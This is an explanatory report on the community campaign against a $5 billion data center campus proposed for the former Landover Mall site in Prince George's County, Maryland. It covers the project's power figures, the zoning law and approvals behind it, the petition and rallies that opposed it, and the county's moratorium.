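# The Campaign Against the $5 Billion Landover Mall Data Center in Maryland

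## What was planned for the former Landover Mall?

Brightseat Tech Park is a $5 billion data center campus that Lerner Enterprises, a real estate company, proposed for the site of the old Landover Mall in Prince George's County, Maryland, just east of Washington, D.C. On November 7, 2026, NPR brought the project to a national audience with *An unexpected activist emerged to help block a $5 billion data center* (2026), which reported that a community effort had blocked the campus. One of the effort's leaders was Taylor Frazier McCollum, who lived less than a mile from the site when she learned of the plan. "Blocked" slightly overstates the outcome, since the same story also describes the project as "on hold", and a television report from earlier that week, republished as WCBM's *Landover data center project faces new hurdle* (2026), described it as "not officially dead". The campus is halted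 but not cancelled, and Lerner would now need the County Council's approval to build it.

### Data centers and their power

A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run software, including AI models, for users elsewhere. The computers, called servers, stand in racks and run day and night. Nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat, so the building also needs a lot of power for the fans, pumps and chillers that remove it.

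Cahill wrote in *Data Center Daze*, a county magazine article, that each of the five buildings planned for Landover would hold 200,000 computers. If that is right, a million computers would share the 820 megawatts (MW) that Lerner gave as the campus's maximum, or 820 watts each, including cooling. A small microwave oven draws about that much, but the computers would run almost constantly. The chips that train and run AI models draw more power than ordinary server chips, often around a kilowatt each, which is a large part of why new data centers need so much more power than older ones.

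A megawatt (MW) is a rate of electricity use, enough for roughly 800 homes by the estimate used for this project. "Hyperscale" usually means a data center that draws about 100 MW or more, but there is no agreed threshold. Under new rules in neighboring Montgomery County, a data center of 25 MW or more counts as large, S&P Global (2026) reported.

Prince George's County built its zoning and tax rules around a different term, the "qualified data center", which comes from Maryland's tax code and is not based on megawatts. According to Nature Forward (2026), an environmental group that has campaigned against the Landover project, the owner must create at least five jobs and invest at least $5 million in equipment, or $2 million in areas that the state classes as Tier I, within three years of applying for a state tax exemption. Both a fairly modest server building and an 820 MW campus can qualify.

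### The site

The land lies just inside the Capital Beltway, the ring highway around Washington, on the north side of Landover Road at Brightseat Road. Data Center Dynamics' *Lerner's Maryland data center campus could total 820MW* reports that Lerner built the mall and opened it in 1972. The mall closed in 2002 and was demolished in 2006, except for the Sears department store, which owned its own land and stayed until 2014. Since then, nearly 90 acres have sat mostly empty. "It was an important gathering place," Shayla Adams-Stafford, the area's council member, told The Washington Post in an article that also ran in The Daily Record as *Data centers spark 'fight for the soul'*.

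Landover is an unincorporated community of about 26,000 people on four square miles. According to Nature Forward, 64 percent of residents are Black and 27 percent are Hispanic or Latino, and the median household income is around $70,000, compared with $102,000 statewide. *The People's Report*, an NAACP assessment critical of the county's data center plans, puts the local poverty rate at 18.3 percent. Several apartment complexes, a park, grocery stores and a children's hospital are next to the mall site, and the Washington Commanders' football stadium is nearby.

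Before the data center, Lerner proposed many other uses for the site at various times, including a hospital and a mix of offices, homes, shops and a hotel. In 2018 it put the land up for sale with a brochure, *Former Landover Mall Site* (2018), that already presented data centers as a possible use. The brochure listed the zoning as "including data" and advertised that the site could take two separate power feeds, so that it would still have power if one failed. It also claimed "No known hazards or adjacent community uses", and the map on the same page shows three schools and a park in the surrounding area.

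The site was a candidate for the new FBI headquarters. Lerner filed a first data center application in August 2023 as a fallback, and three months later the government picked a site in Greenbelt, elsewhere in the county. Early in 2024, the company filed its plan for Brightseat Tech Park, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Lerner files to develop 4 million sq ft data center campus*.

The Coalition for Smarter Growth's *Testimony* to the county's Planning Board argued that the site was a sensible place for a data center. The coalition, which campaigns for walkable development near transit, said the land was already paved and had roads and utilities, and that building there would spare open countryside and the more valuable land next to Metro stations. It liked the plan's two parks and its walking and cycling improvements. It also asked for small shops along Landover Road to soften the bulk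 of the buildings, and wanted the county to ensure that ordinary electricity customers would not pay for grid upgrades.

The site's size made it an odd fit for a data center. Ben Mann of the real estate firm Cushman & Wakefield told the Prince George's County Data Center Task Force that a project depends on zoning, power, water and fiber-optic cable. According to the summary in the task force's *Qualified Data Centers in Prince George's County* (2025), Mann named power and site size as the major hurdles, referring to sites of 250 to 300 acres. The Landover site is about a third of that size.

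### Size, cost and power

The acreage and the floor area are the firmest of the project's figures, because they appear in the county's own records. Prince George's County DPIE's *DPIE Issues Notable Permits* (2024), a list from the county's permitting department, includes an 87-acre project with a data center of 4.1 million square feet, under the heading "Flex/Warehouse". Eighty-seven acres is about 3.8 million square feet. The planned floors therefore add up to more than the ground they would stand on, and since roads and equipment yards need room too, the buildings would have to be several stories high. (Cahill compared the site to 71 football fields. That is right for the floor space; the land would hold about 66.)

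The cost and power figures for the project come from Lerner. Brendel (2024), in *$5B Data Center Campus on Former Landover Mall Footprint Could Break Ground*, cites an email from Lerner's Jaclyn Cohen that gave figures of up to 820 MW and about $5 billion in capital investment, with a start in 2026 or 2027. The company also supplied a drawing of five buildings. The Prince George's County Economic Development Corporation, the agency that works to attract businesses to the county, repeated the $5 billion figure but added "according to Lerner".

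Neither of them broke the sum down. Spread over 820 MW, it comes to about $6 million per megawatt. That would cover much of the cost of buildings, wiring and cooling, but not halls full of AI chips, which cost several times as much per megawatt. Unless Lerner had ordinary servers in mind, the figure probably leaves out most of the computers, which a tenant would normally bring.

The Daily Record reports that 820 MW could power 656,000 homes at any given time, far more homes than there are in Prince George's County, which has nearly a million residents. The comparison is fair, since it works out to 1.25 kilowatts per home, or about 10,950 kilowatt-hours a year, which is close to what an average American household uses. At full load all year (820 MW for 8,760 hours), the campus would use about 7.2 terawatt-hours. Actual use would be lower, because 820 MW was a ceiling and data centers seldom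 run at their limit. At 90 percent load, the campus would use about 6.5 terawatt-hours a year.

Very few data centers are this big. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Colossus 2, the largest AI data center then operating, had 946 MW of IT power. That figure covers only the computers, while Lerner's "power consumption" would normally include cooling. With typical overhead, the computers at Landover might have accounted for 600 to 700 MW. The county's five existing data centers are not a useful comparison; Brendel called the Landover project the county's largest to date.

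Some accounts describe five buildings of about 100 MW each, or 500 MW in total, rather than 820 MW. Both figures come from Lerner. According to Nature Forward, the company first proposed about 100 MW per building, then estimated 820 MW for the whole campus, or 164 MW per building, in a 2024 presentation. Lerner has not publicly explained the increase. Denser racks of computers would account for it, but that is a guess. Over 4.1 million square feet, the two estimates work out to 122 and 200 watts per square foot. Neither is unreasonable, since a campus that Lerner's buyer planned in Virginia falls between them at 168.

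Greenbelt News Review's *What's the Deal with Data Centers?* gives a third version of the plan, with 800,000 square feet and 300 MW. The floor area is close to that of one of the five buildings, which may explain the mistake. The 300 MW figure matches neither of Lerner's estimates.

### The developer and the missing tenant

Lerner Enterprises is based in Rockville, Maryland, and belongs to the family of the late Theodore Lerner, who owned the Washington Nationals baseball team. The formal applicant at Landover is Brightseat Associates LLC, an affiliate of Lerner and another developer, The Tower Cos. Lerner's holdings include offices, apartments, hotels and sports venues, but Nature Forward found no other data centers among them.

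Lerner has come close once, in Gainesville, Virginia, where it applied for a permit to put a data center on 103 acres. Six months later, in 2022, it sold the land to NTT, a Japanese technology company. GlobeSt's *NTT Buys 103-Acre Site for 2M SF Data Campus in Northern VA* (2022) put the price at $257.4 million, or about $2.5 million an acre. NTT then announced a campus of four buildings with two million square feet and 336 MW, according to Data Center Dynamics' *NTT plans 336MW campus in Gainesville, Virginia*.

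Lerner may have had the same thing in mind for Landover, though it has not said so. Land there might not sell for as much as land in Gainesville, because Gainesville adjoins the largest cluster of data centers in the country. But a developer with approved plans has something to sell even if it never builds. The county's task force was targeting this sort of project when it recommended that the county discourage "speculative" data centers.

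Lerner named no tenant when it released its figures in October 2024, and the reporting since then, through NPR's story, identifies no company that had agreed to move in. The reporting also mentions no agreement with a utility to supply the power. The 2018 brochure promised that the site could take two feeds, but that was not a contract for 820 MW. By January 2026 Lerner had not applied for any further permits, according to Adams-Stafford, and the company did not answer the Post's questions.

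Nature Forward notes that Maryland developers need not disclose how they plan to generate power on a site. The state has since created a registry of data centers' energy and water use, but it does not take effect until January 2027. State Senator Katie Fry Hester said in Inside Climate News' *Maryland County Adopts a Two-year Moratorium on Data Center Development* that the registry could expose "phantom load", the demand that appears on paper when developers file duplicate requests in several places.

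Lerner announced no AI use for the site, though opponents often call the project an AI data center. Cahill linked the county's interest in the industry to the rise of generative AI, while The BayNet's *Prince George's County* described servers for cloud computing and digital infrastructure. The most likely customer was an AI company or one of the big cloud firms, but this is an inference from the campus's planned power capacity and the state of the market in 2024.

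### The county's government

The county's Planning Board approved the Landover plan in 2024. M-NCPPC's *The 2023 Annual Report on Growth, Prince George's County, Maryland* explains that the board, which the county government appoints, administers the rules for dividing land. The elected County Council writes the zoning laws, and the elected county executive, Aisha Braveboy, runs the departments, including the one that issues building permits.

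## How was the project approved before most neighbors knew of it?

The County Council made the most important decision in March 2021, three years before the Planning Board voted on Brightseat Tech Park. It changed the zoning law so that data centers could be built in much of the county without a council vote or a hearing on the buildings. When Lerner applied, the main step left was a review by an appointed board, a process few residents follow. By the time Frazier McCollum started her petition in June 2025, Lerner needed only permits.

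### The five stages

A large project in Prince George's County goes through five stages, in an order that Nature Forward has summarized from the county code.

| Stage | Who decides | Is the public heard? | Landover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning | County Council | Yes, when the council changes the law | Council allowed data centers by right in 2021 |
| Preliminary plan of subdivision | Planning Board | Disputed, but the board took written comments | Board approved it in March 2024 |
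| Detailed site plan | Planning Board | Yes, at a hearing | Exempt |
| Final plat | Planning Board | Little left to argue about | Lerner won approval in October 2024 |
| Grading, building and occupancy permits | Permitting department staff | No hearing | No application as of January 2026 |

"By right" means that an owner who meets the written rules can go ahead, and officials cannot refuse just because they or the neighbors would prefer something else. The final plat is the map of the new lots that goes into the land records.

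The Maryland Tech Council's *General Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026), a chart from an industry group, lists typical durations across the state: 12 to 24 months for a rezoning, 12 to 18 for a preliminary plan, 6 to 9 for a site plan, and 3 to 5 for grading and building permits together. A county that allows data centers by right and doesn't require a site plan can therefore save a developer up to 33 months. It also removes two of the occasions on which residents can object in public.

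### The 2021 law

The council made both changes in a single bill, CB-001-2021. The bill created "qualified data center" as a land use and allowed it in industrial zones, several commercial and mixed-use zones, and the rural residential zone. The Prince George's County Data Center Task Force traces the exemption from review to Section 27-464.10 of the zoning ordinance then in force. That section exempted data centers from the detailed site plan and the earlier, rougher conceptual site plan, both of which required public hearings. The county replaced its zoning ordinance in April 2022 but kept data centers as a by-right use and kept the exemption everywhere except on agricultural land.

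A data center may have been legal at Landover even before the law. Lerner's 2018 brochure listed the zoning as "including data". If the brochure was right, the law's main effect at Landover was to remove the hearings.

Developers still had to meet the county's design standards for height, lot coverage, noise, screening and the look of the main façades, which the task force judged stricter than those in many other places. But without a site plan hearing, neighbors had no public opportunity to argue about how the standards applied to a particular building. One provision required developers to mail information to a wide set of people 30 days before applying, but it covered only the rural residential zone, which probably did not include the former mall site.

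David Iannucci, who then headed the county's Economic Development Corporation, told a council committee in February 2021 that the bill would help Prince George's compete with places without a long permitting process. According to The Daily Record, he estimated that a $500 million data center would bring in about $66 million in property taxes over ten years. He hoped to attract one new data center a year for five years.

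Jolene Ivey, who represented the Landover area on the council at the time, gave a similar account in a news report quoted in Nature Forward's *Stop the Data Center at Landover Mall*. She said the county was desperate for new sources of growth in 2020 and was losing out to neighbors such as Frederick County, which approved projects faster. Approval in Prince George's could take more than a year, but officials wanted developers to be able to start digging within 90 days.

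These arguments were reasonable for the projects that officials had in mind. But the legal category had a minimum investment and no maximum, so the exemption Iannucci was defending for a $500 million building also applied to the $5 billion Landover campus. Baltimore County similarly passed a data center law in 2024, and council member Pat Young later told The BayNet that when he voted, he had pictured "like, a 1990s data center. How big could it be?"

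### Who objected in 2021?

The bill first appeared on January 12, 2021, according to Prince George's County Council's *Progress of Legislation (Council Bill)* (2021), and became law 63 days later. Two members, Thomas Dernoga and Calvin Hawkins, had offered a rival bill, CB-003-2021, which seems to have left out the rural residential zone. It stalled in committee on February 4. Both then joined the main bill as sponsors, and by the day of the vote all eleven members were sponsors.

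Residents had a limited chance to hear of the bill. The council ordered newspaper notices for March 4 and March 11, ahead of a hearing on March 16. Because of the pandemic, the hearing was online only, and anyone who wanted to speak had to register by 3 p.m. the day before. Prince George's County Council's *Notice of Public Hearings* (2021) listed the zones where the bill would allow data centers "under certain circumstances". It did not mention that the bill would end site plan hearings for data centers, the change that would matter most in Landover three years later.

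The hearing on the bill opened at noon. According to Prince George's County Council's *Meeting Minutes* (2021), the only person who had signed up to speak, an attorney, did not attend. The Daily Record reports that the attorney had signed up to oppose the bill, but the minutes don't record a position. Some residents had sent letters opposing it. The council passed the bill 11–0 and suspended its rules so the law would take effect the same day. By 12:33, the council had also argued over the financing of a mental health facility and moved on to a briefing about redistricting.

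The following month Angela Alsobrooks, then the county executive, said in her state of the economy address that her office was paving the way for "high-value data centers". That drew little reaction either. "I don't think data centers in general were on people's radar back then," Greg Smith, an environmental activist from Hyattsville, told the Post. No one had proposed a data center for Landover yet, so residents there would have had to object to a general change in the zoning code because it might one day affect them.

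### The Planning Board's approval in 2024

Lerner filed its first application in August 2023, and the Planning Board approved the preliminary plan in March 2024. In roughly the same period, the county's permitting department approved the project's "site development concept" in an engineering review that normally deals with drainage.

The board was reviewing a preliminary plan, which settles how an owner may divide the land and whether the surrounding roads and public services are adequate. It was not deciding whether a data center belonged on the site, because the council had settled that for every site in the permitted zones when it passed the 2021 law. This is also why the project needed no council vote, as Sayles noted in the Afro, a Baltimore newspaper. The council could normally have stepped in later, at the site plan stage, but it had given up that chance.

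Nature Forward says the board approved the project "quietly" and "without notice or opportunity to comment publicly". The petition, *Stop Data Center at Former Landover Mall Site*, is milder, accusing the county of "minimal transparency" and of failing to inform or engage residents adequately before the final approval. Ivey has defended the process as transparent.

The Coalition for Smarter Growth sent the board written testimony supporting the project, addressed to the board's chair, Peter Shapiro, so the claim that nobody could comment is wrong. The coalition asked for fewer traffic lanes, tighter corners at intersections and better buses to nearby Metro stations, so outsiders could evidently find out what Lerner was proposing.

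Planning staff usually write a report on each application and recommend a decision to the board. An agenda of the Prince George's County Planning Board (2025), for example, lists a preliminary plan that staff recommended approving with conditions. Prince George's County Planning Department's *Preliminary Plan of Subdivision 4-21003*, the report on a housing project in Suitland, opens by encouraging "all interested persons" to become a "person of record", meaning someone who has registered an interest in the case. It gives a web page and a telephone number for registering.

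It is less clear whether the law guaranteed a hearing, because the county's own task force gave two answers. In the summary of its report, it attributed a breakdown of trust to "the current lack of public hearings" on preliminary plans. In its chapter on the existing rules, it wrote that the subdivision regulations "may require a public hearing". The second statement is more careful and fits better with how the board handles other cases.

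The complaint about notice is much stronger. The task force found that residents "often learn of projects only after approvals have already been granted", and The BayNet reports that this happened to most of the neighbors in Landover. Notice in land-use cases usually goes to property owners and registered civic groups, but many of the people nearest the mall site live in apartments, so a renter there could easily have heard nothing even if Lerner and the board had followed every rule. A coalition with a policy director, whose job includes reading planning agendas, was much better placed to find out.

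Some of the county's elected officials have since sided with residents. At a task force meeting in September 2025, council member Krystal Oriadha told residents that earlier leaders had "made decisions that didn't center you, that didn't include you, and we apologize", according to WTOP's *Dozens rally in Prince George’s County against data center project* (2025).

Better notice might not have changed the result. Neighbors who came to the board in March 2024 could have argued about traffic or the layout of the lots. But their main objections were to the noise, the diesel generators, the electricity use and having a data center there at all, and a preliminary plan mostly doesn't decide those issues. The coalition also asked for less bulky buildings along Landover Road, but that was a matter for a detailed site plan, which the project didn't need.

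### From the plat to the permits

Lerner won approval of the final plat on October 16, 2024, Brendel reported two weeks later. At this stage the Prince George's County Planning Board mainly checks that the map matches what it has already approved. In one of its agendas (Prince George's County Planning Board, 2026), the entry for a final plat consists largely of a finding that it is "in conformance" with the preliminary plan. Someone who first heard of the Landover project in October 2024 would have had little left to contest.

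Nature Forward's list of the stages does not mark the plat as done, which makes the project look slightly less advanced than it was. After October 2024, the county's only remaining decisions were on permits, which staff issue when the drawings meet the code. A large project may also need state permits, such as those for road access and stormwater. The petition came eight months after the plat. In July 2026, Nature Forward warned that Lerner could still apply for permits once the county executive's temporary hold on them ended.

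The process took about 14 months from the first application to the plat. That was quick by the standards of the Maryland Tech Council's chart, but much longer than the 90 days officials had wanted in 2021. The subdivision process made up most of what a developer still had to complete before seeking permits, and the county executive tried to cut it next.

### The 2024 bill

Alsobrooks's second bill, CB-052-2024, would have exempted data centers from the preliminary plan as well. Developers with properly zoned land would then have needed only permits and, where required, a plat. The bill came too late to affect Landover, which already had its preliminary plan, but for later projects it would have removed the Planning Board's only remaining review of roads and services.

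This time people turned up to a public hearing, in November 2024. Smith and other residents questioned the promised benefits and raised concerns about the industry's effects on the environment. The council decided to hold the bill back from a final vote and work on it further the next year.

The members gave mostly practical reasons. One council member had pointed to the tax revenue in Loudoun County, Virginia. Wala Blegay replied that Loudoun earned it from nearly 200 data centers, and that the revenue Prince George's could expect was "not a windfall of money", according to WTOP's *Why Prince George’s Co. voted against data centers* (2024). Ivey, who chaired the council by then, still thought it would have to pass the bill eventually, and complained that a storage center in her district had taken five years to get built. But she wanted the county to first make sure data centers could get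 electricity without burdening homeowners.

The task force later said instead that strong community opposition, driven by worries about transparency, led the council to shelve the bill and then commission a study of data centers. Both explanations are probably partly true. Ivey's remarks show that the council had not turned against the industry, and a delay let members respond to the objections without rejecting the idea. Alsobrooks's departure for the U.S. Senate that winter also helped the opponents by removing the bill's main backer. The bill made no progress in 2025.

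### The Loudoun model

Prince George's was copying a method that had worked, at least commercially, in Loudoun County, about 30 miles west of Washington. Loudoun treated data centers as a kind of office until 2014 and allowed them by right in many areas, which meant that neither the planning commission nor the elected Board of Supervisors reviewed an application if it met the written rules. The BayNet credits this approach with helping to attract Loudoun's roughly 200 data centers.

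While Prince George's was trying to catch up with Loudoun in attracting data centers, Loudoun was already tightening its rules. Its supervisors began revising them in July 2024, four months after the Landover approval, and ended by-right approval across the county on March 18, 2025. Each new data center now needs a special exception, which the supervisors can grant, with or without conditions, or refuse after a public hearing. They also passed a resolution on how to treat applications already in progress, and left the detailed standards for buildings and electrical substations to a second phase.

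Frederick County, the rival Ivey had mentioned, was also reconsidering its approach to data centers. Its county executive set up a working group in June 2023 to learn from northern Virginia's experience, and the group published its report in March 2024, the same month the Planning Board approved the Landover project. Some places still allow data centers by right. New Albany, Ohio, permits them as offices with an expedited staff review, though it steers them into a planned business park.

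In November 2024, when the Prince George's council took up the bill to speed approvals further, the two counties it most wanted to compete with were moving toward more review. Loudoun had about 200 data centers before it gave the public a hearing on each new one, while in Prince George's the argument began before Lerner had applied for a building permit.

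## Who organized against the data center, and how?

Taylor Frazier McCollum started her petition against the Landover data center in June 2025, and for two months hardly anyone signed it. Many more people signed it after the Party for Socialism and Liberation (PSL), a small Marxist party with a branch in Washington, promoted it online. The party helped organize the rallies that followed, and dozens of environmental, student and neighborhood groups joined in over the next year. Some wanted the county to ban data centers, while others would have accepted them under strict conditions.

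### Taylor Frazier McCollum

Frazier McCollum is a cosmetologist who remembers trick-or-treating at Landover Mall as a child. After the waxing center where she worked cut its pay, she could no longer afford her rent, and in 2024 she and her young daughter were evicted. She told NPR that they moved around and were living in her grandfather's home, less than a mile from the mall site, when she heard about Lerner's plan. She told Sayles that her mother's house is also within a mile of the site.

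NPR found Frazier McCollum unusual because many land-use activists are defending homes they own. A renter would breathe the same air as a homeowner but has no property value to protect, and may move away before construction starts. Frazier McCollum's relatives did have property to protect, though. Her petition mentioned property values, and in September 2026 she asked the County Council for a roof repair fund, which would help with her grandfather's home.

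She had more political experience than some coverage suggests. Capital News Service's *Battles over data centers intensify in the State House and communities* (2026) reported that she had "never been deeply involved in local politics" before the data center. But according to the Ellis/Andrews campaign, the Green Party ticket for governor that she joined in 2026, she led a youth program at 15, canvassed for Barack Obama in Florida during college, and later worked on cannabis policy in Washington. She has been a Green Party member for over a decade. Both accounts can be true, since none of that earlier work involved county zoning.

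### The petition

The petition was created on June 21, 2025, according to its page, which is better evidence than the July date reported by Streetcar Suburbs News and Nature Forward. In the petition, Frazier McCollum accepted that data centers were "necessary in a digital age" and asked Lerner and the county to halt construction plans and talk to residents, but she did not yet ask for a ban.

She had collected only 100 signatures after two months, according to The Black Explosion's *‘I’m doing it for our collective future’* (2026). Then the PSL interviewed her and promoted the petition on its Instagram page and national website. She told Streetcar Suburbs News that those two pages carried it "further than I would have ever carried it by myself". In a September 7 update to signers, *Next steps in the fight!* (2025), she reported 12,705 signatures and set a goal of 15,000 by the rally three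 days later. The Diamondback (2025), the University of Maryland's student newspaper, reported that the petition had passed 20,000 by September 18. The Banner, a Maryland news outlet, put it above 24,000 the following July.

| Date | Signatures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late August 2025 | About 100 | The Black Explosion |
| September 7, 2025 | 12,705 | Frazier McCollum |
| September 18, 2025 | Over 20,000 | The Diamondback |
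| Early January 2026 | Over 21,000 | The Daily Record |
| By April 2026 | Over 22,500; about 23,000 | Sayles; Capital News Service |
| July 2026 | Over 24,000 | The Banner |
| November 7, 2026 | Over 25,000 | NPR |

About four-fifths of the signatures had come in by mid-September 2025, most of them within a few weeks. Only about 5,000 more came in over the next 14 months.

Nature Forward described 23,000 of the signers as "residents", but people could sign without living in the county. Of the three signers whose comments appear on the petition page, one gave a hometown in the county (Hyattsville) and the others gave Severn and Waldorf, which are outside it. The comments from Hyattsville and Severn share most of their wording, so at least one of the two people probably copied it. If all 25,000 signers did live in Prince George's, they would be about 2.5 percent of its population. That's a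 lot of people for a local zoning dispute, but the petition doesn't measure what most residents thought, because it gave supporters of the project no way to register their view.

The Landover petition was useful mainly for reaching people. It had no legal force, unlike the one in Frederick County, where opponents of a data center ordinance gathered signatures to put it to a public vote. Landover signers could email officials through the website, and on September 11 the site's staff shared a reply from council member Wanika Fisher's office, which was only an acknowledgment (*Update from the Change.org Civic Engagement Team*, 2025). The updates to signers probably mattered more, because Frazier McCollum used them to announce rallies and meetings for the next several months.

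### The September rally and the task force

On September 10, 2025, protesters gathered in the rain outside the planning commission's headquarters in Largo, where the county's data center task force was about to meet. Many of them then went inside to watch the meeting. The Washington Informer and WTOP put the crowd in the dozens, while FOX 5 DC's *Prince George's County residents protest proposed data center* reported at least 300.

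The speakers came from the neighborhood, the PSL, and the antiwar ANSWER Coalition. Shayla Adams-Stafford, the area's council member, accused the site's owner of "intentional blight" for leaving the land empty. According to Nature Forward, several council members said they had not known how fast the project was moving and blamed their predecessors.

Angry residents disrupted the task force's meeting, even though the task force could only make recommendations and had no authority over the Landover project. The project wasn't on the agenda, WTOP reported, and the public could not testify. Several council members who attended declared their opposition to the project at the meeting. The county executive and the council both paused data center approvals the following week.

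Frazier McCollum went to the council meeting to thank the members and told The Diamondback that it made her proud of the county. By early 2026 she was warier, and told Sayles that the pause was sincere but that officials had acted "because they know we're watching".

### The October meeting

The task force and county planners invited the public to a session at a Landover sports complex on October 25. Nature Forward's *Stop the Data Center in Landover!* (2025), a flyer in English and Spanish, called on people to "pack the room". About 300 came, according to Streetcar Suburbs News. Around 50 of them had first gathered outside for a press conference with the PSL.

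The Prince George's County Planning Department worked with Gensler, an architecture firm, to run its public engagement session as a workshop. In *The Landover Data Center Fight*, Kerley gave a resident's account. People sat at tables with large sheets of paper and sticky notes, and for each concern they had to suggest a way to reduce it. One sheet was for listing the benefits of a data center, and people at Kerley's table responded with notes reading "no benefits".

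Residents had expected an open forum and argued with council members Krystal Oriadha and Wala Blegay about the format. The members replied that small tables would let everyone contribute, including people too shy to use a microphone, rather than only the 20 or so who might otherwise speak. After an hour, half the scheduled time, they agreed to use both formats.

Kerley opposed the project, but the members' argument for the tables was reasonable. However, the exercise suited a project whose details were still open to discussion, and most people in the room wanted to stop this one. Kerley suggested an anonymous survey at the door, which would have included the shy people without requiring anyone to propose a remedy. The council released a survey by December, but Frazier McCollum urged her signers to complete it in *Urgent ask of Prince George’s Residents* (2025), so its results would also lean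 toward people who already felt strongly.

### From the State House to the July rally

The campaign continued through the winter, when few new people were signing. It offered free lawn signs and held a meeting at a library in Bladensburg to discuss the task force's report. In *Upcoming Opportunities to Talk to County Leadership* (2026), Frazier McCollum provided talking points for the county executive's budget session, where each speaker would have about three minutes. By then she was calling for a permanent ban on hyperscale data centers in the county. The campaign spoke to more than 50 students and staff at Bowie State University in April, according to her update *NO AI DATA CENTERS* (2026).

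Frazier McCollum also testified before Maryland legislators. The General Assembly considered at least 17 data center bills in its 2026 session and passed two, Capital News Service reported. One, the Utility RELIEF Act, is meant to make data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need.

The campaign also tried to influence elections. Frazier McCollum said in April that her supporters would vote for candidates who backed a moratorium or a ban, and she later endorsed some. The local chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America, an allied group, backed Adams-Stafford's re-election in *DSA for Shayla Adams-Stafford 2026*. After the June primary, Frazier McCollum joined the Green Party's campaign for governor as its data center organizer. The campaign announced that voters across Maryland had removed "pro-data-center incumbents", but incumbents lose for many reasons, and the campaign had an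 obvious interest in attributing the losses to data centers.

On July 1, 2026, she spoke at another rally, outside the county administration building in Largo. The council adopted its two-year moratorium six days later, according to WTOP's *Prince George’s Co. extends pause on hyperscale data center development* (2026). She called the moratorium a "temporary stalling tactic" and told The Banner that she wanted a full ban on data centers in Maryland. A little over a year earlier, she had been demanding more consultation about one site.

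### The groups and their disagreements

Staci Hartwell, a founding member of the South County Environmental Justice Coalition, had worked on the issue for years before the petition. She sat on the task force, where she pushed for an official study of health effects. She told NPR that she had struggled to get traction until Frazier McCollum got involved. Earlier opponents had mostly argued about zoning text and tax rules, but the Landover plan gave people a specific place to picture. Oriadha told Inside Climate News that it "awakened everyone" to the possibility of a data center in someone's backyard.

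Nature Forward lists the PSL as the campaign's main organizer. Yifan Huang, a party member, told Streetcar Suburbs News that activists had been doing the task force's job by bringing people to its meetings. Action Network's *Demand Prince George's County Officials Enact a Ban on AI Data Centers*, a form letter the campaign asked supporters to send, linked data centers to electricity bills, immigration raids and AI targeting in war. Hartwell made a narrower case. She told The Washington Informer that "This isn't an anti-technology fight" and that she was defending public health and people who pay electricity bills.

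In the *Community Sign On Letter*, the campaign demanded that the Landover project be canceled. Its 38 signers included the PSL, ten current or former local officials, a Lutheran synod, a farm and a meadery. Two of the officials were from Glenarden, the small city next to the mall site.

In November 2025, 30 groups and community leaders sent the other letter, *County Data Center Task Force Report and Critical Next Steps* (2025), asking the council to keep its pause until independent experts had compared every option. They complained that the task force had considered only hyperscale campuses or no data centers at all, and gave "edge" data centers of 1 to 15 MW as an example of a middle option. The largest of those would draw less than 2 percent of the power planned for Landover. The signers said they weren't recommending any option. Hartwell's coalition and the PSL both signed, though the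 PSL was soon campaigning for a ban.

Kamita Gray's position was further from the PSL's. Gray leads a neighborhood coalition for environmental justice and civil rights, based around Brandywine in the south of the county. She told Sayles that data centers were "not inherently negative". If the Landover project went ahead, she wanted binding guarantees on the grid, water and noise, along with long-term health monitoring.

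Frazier McCollum doubted that anyone would enforce such promises. She asked The Banner which agency would check the noise, and said that a $100,000 fine would be "a slap on the wrist" for a billion-dollar company. Contracts between developers and local governments can be more specific. One in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, caps a data center's daily water use and allows generator tests only in the daytime. A county could also set much larger penalties, but it would still need inspectors and the will to use them. Gray was worried about enforcement too, so she asked for binding commitments. She and Frazier McCollum disagreed about whether the county could be trusted to hold a developer to them.

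Location was another reason to push for a ban. The campaign's form letter warned that officials who opposed the Landover project might still accept data centers in the county's southern districts, which already have a lot of pollution. Brandywine is in that area, so stopping only the Landover project could have pushed data centers toward Gray's members.

### Who wanted the site developed?

Most of the opponents wanted something built on the mall site. "Yes, we need to develop the site," Frazier McCollum said at the September rally, before calling Lerner's plan a "bottom of the barrel offer". Blegay favored a mix of uses. Hartwell suggested something like Ridge Square, a development in Northwest Washington with homes, shops and restaurants. These were suggestions rather than competing bids, and several of Lerner's own plans for offices, homes and shops had already failed.

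Support for the data center itself is much harder to find among residents. Darron Witten, who had worked in data centers for 15 years, was the only person to speak in favor at the October meeting. He said that new backup generators don't pollute. They do, but much less than old ones. The crowd booed and heckled him, which gave anyone who agreed with him little reason to speak up, so the meeting isn't good evidence of how rare his view was.

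### What the campaign cost Frazier McCollum

Frazier McCollum gave up paid work to attend meetings and knock on doors, and she relied on her family for rides and childcare. People in data center circles came to know her as "the Landover girl". Hartwell and others found grants that let her take her message to Black communities fighting data centers in Atlanta and Memphis, and to Zambia. These grants and small donations toward lawn signs are the only funding reported for the Landover campaign, though some conservative groups claim foreign or billionaire money is behind the national movement, according to The Spectator's *Data Centers*.

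When Frazier McCollum asked for the roof repair fund at the September 2026 council meeting, Fisher said she didn't see where the money would come from. Fisher, who supports letting some data center projects proceed, said that data centers were "worth the hard discussion". Some of Frazier McCollum's supporters want her to run for office, but she told NPR that she first wants to pay off her debts and find a home.

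## What did the county do, and how much of it was due to the campaign?

Between April 2025 and fall 2026, Prince George's County set up a task force on data centers, stopped taking permit applications for them, paused planning applications, and changed the law that had let the Landover project go ahead without a council vote. The campaign did not cause the task force, which the County Council created two months before Frazier McCollum started her petition. The campaign was probably the main reason for the September 2025 pauses. Its part in the two-year moratorium of July 2026 is harder to judge, because several other Maryland counties paused data centers at about the same time.

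The council's two pauses seem to have had no effect on the Landover project when they were adopted. Lerner already had its preliminary plan and final plat, so until fall 2026 only the county executive's hold on permits blocked the project.

| Date | Measure | What it did | Effect on Landover |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 15, 2025 | CR-016-2025 | Created the task force | None |
| September 15, 2025 | First permit hold | Stopped permit applications until December 31 | Blocked permits |
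| September 16, 2025 | CR-098-2025 | Paused preliminary plans for 180 days | None, since it had its plan |
| January 23, 2026 | Executive Order 1-2026 | Extended the permit hold to April 30 | Blocked permits |
| May 2026 | Further extension | Extended the hold to June 30 | Blocked permits |
| June 29, 2026 | Executive Order 15-2026 | Extended the hold, almost certainly to September 30 | Blocked permits |
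| July 7, 2026 | CR-066-2026 | Paused preliminary plans and detailed site plans for up to two years | None at first |
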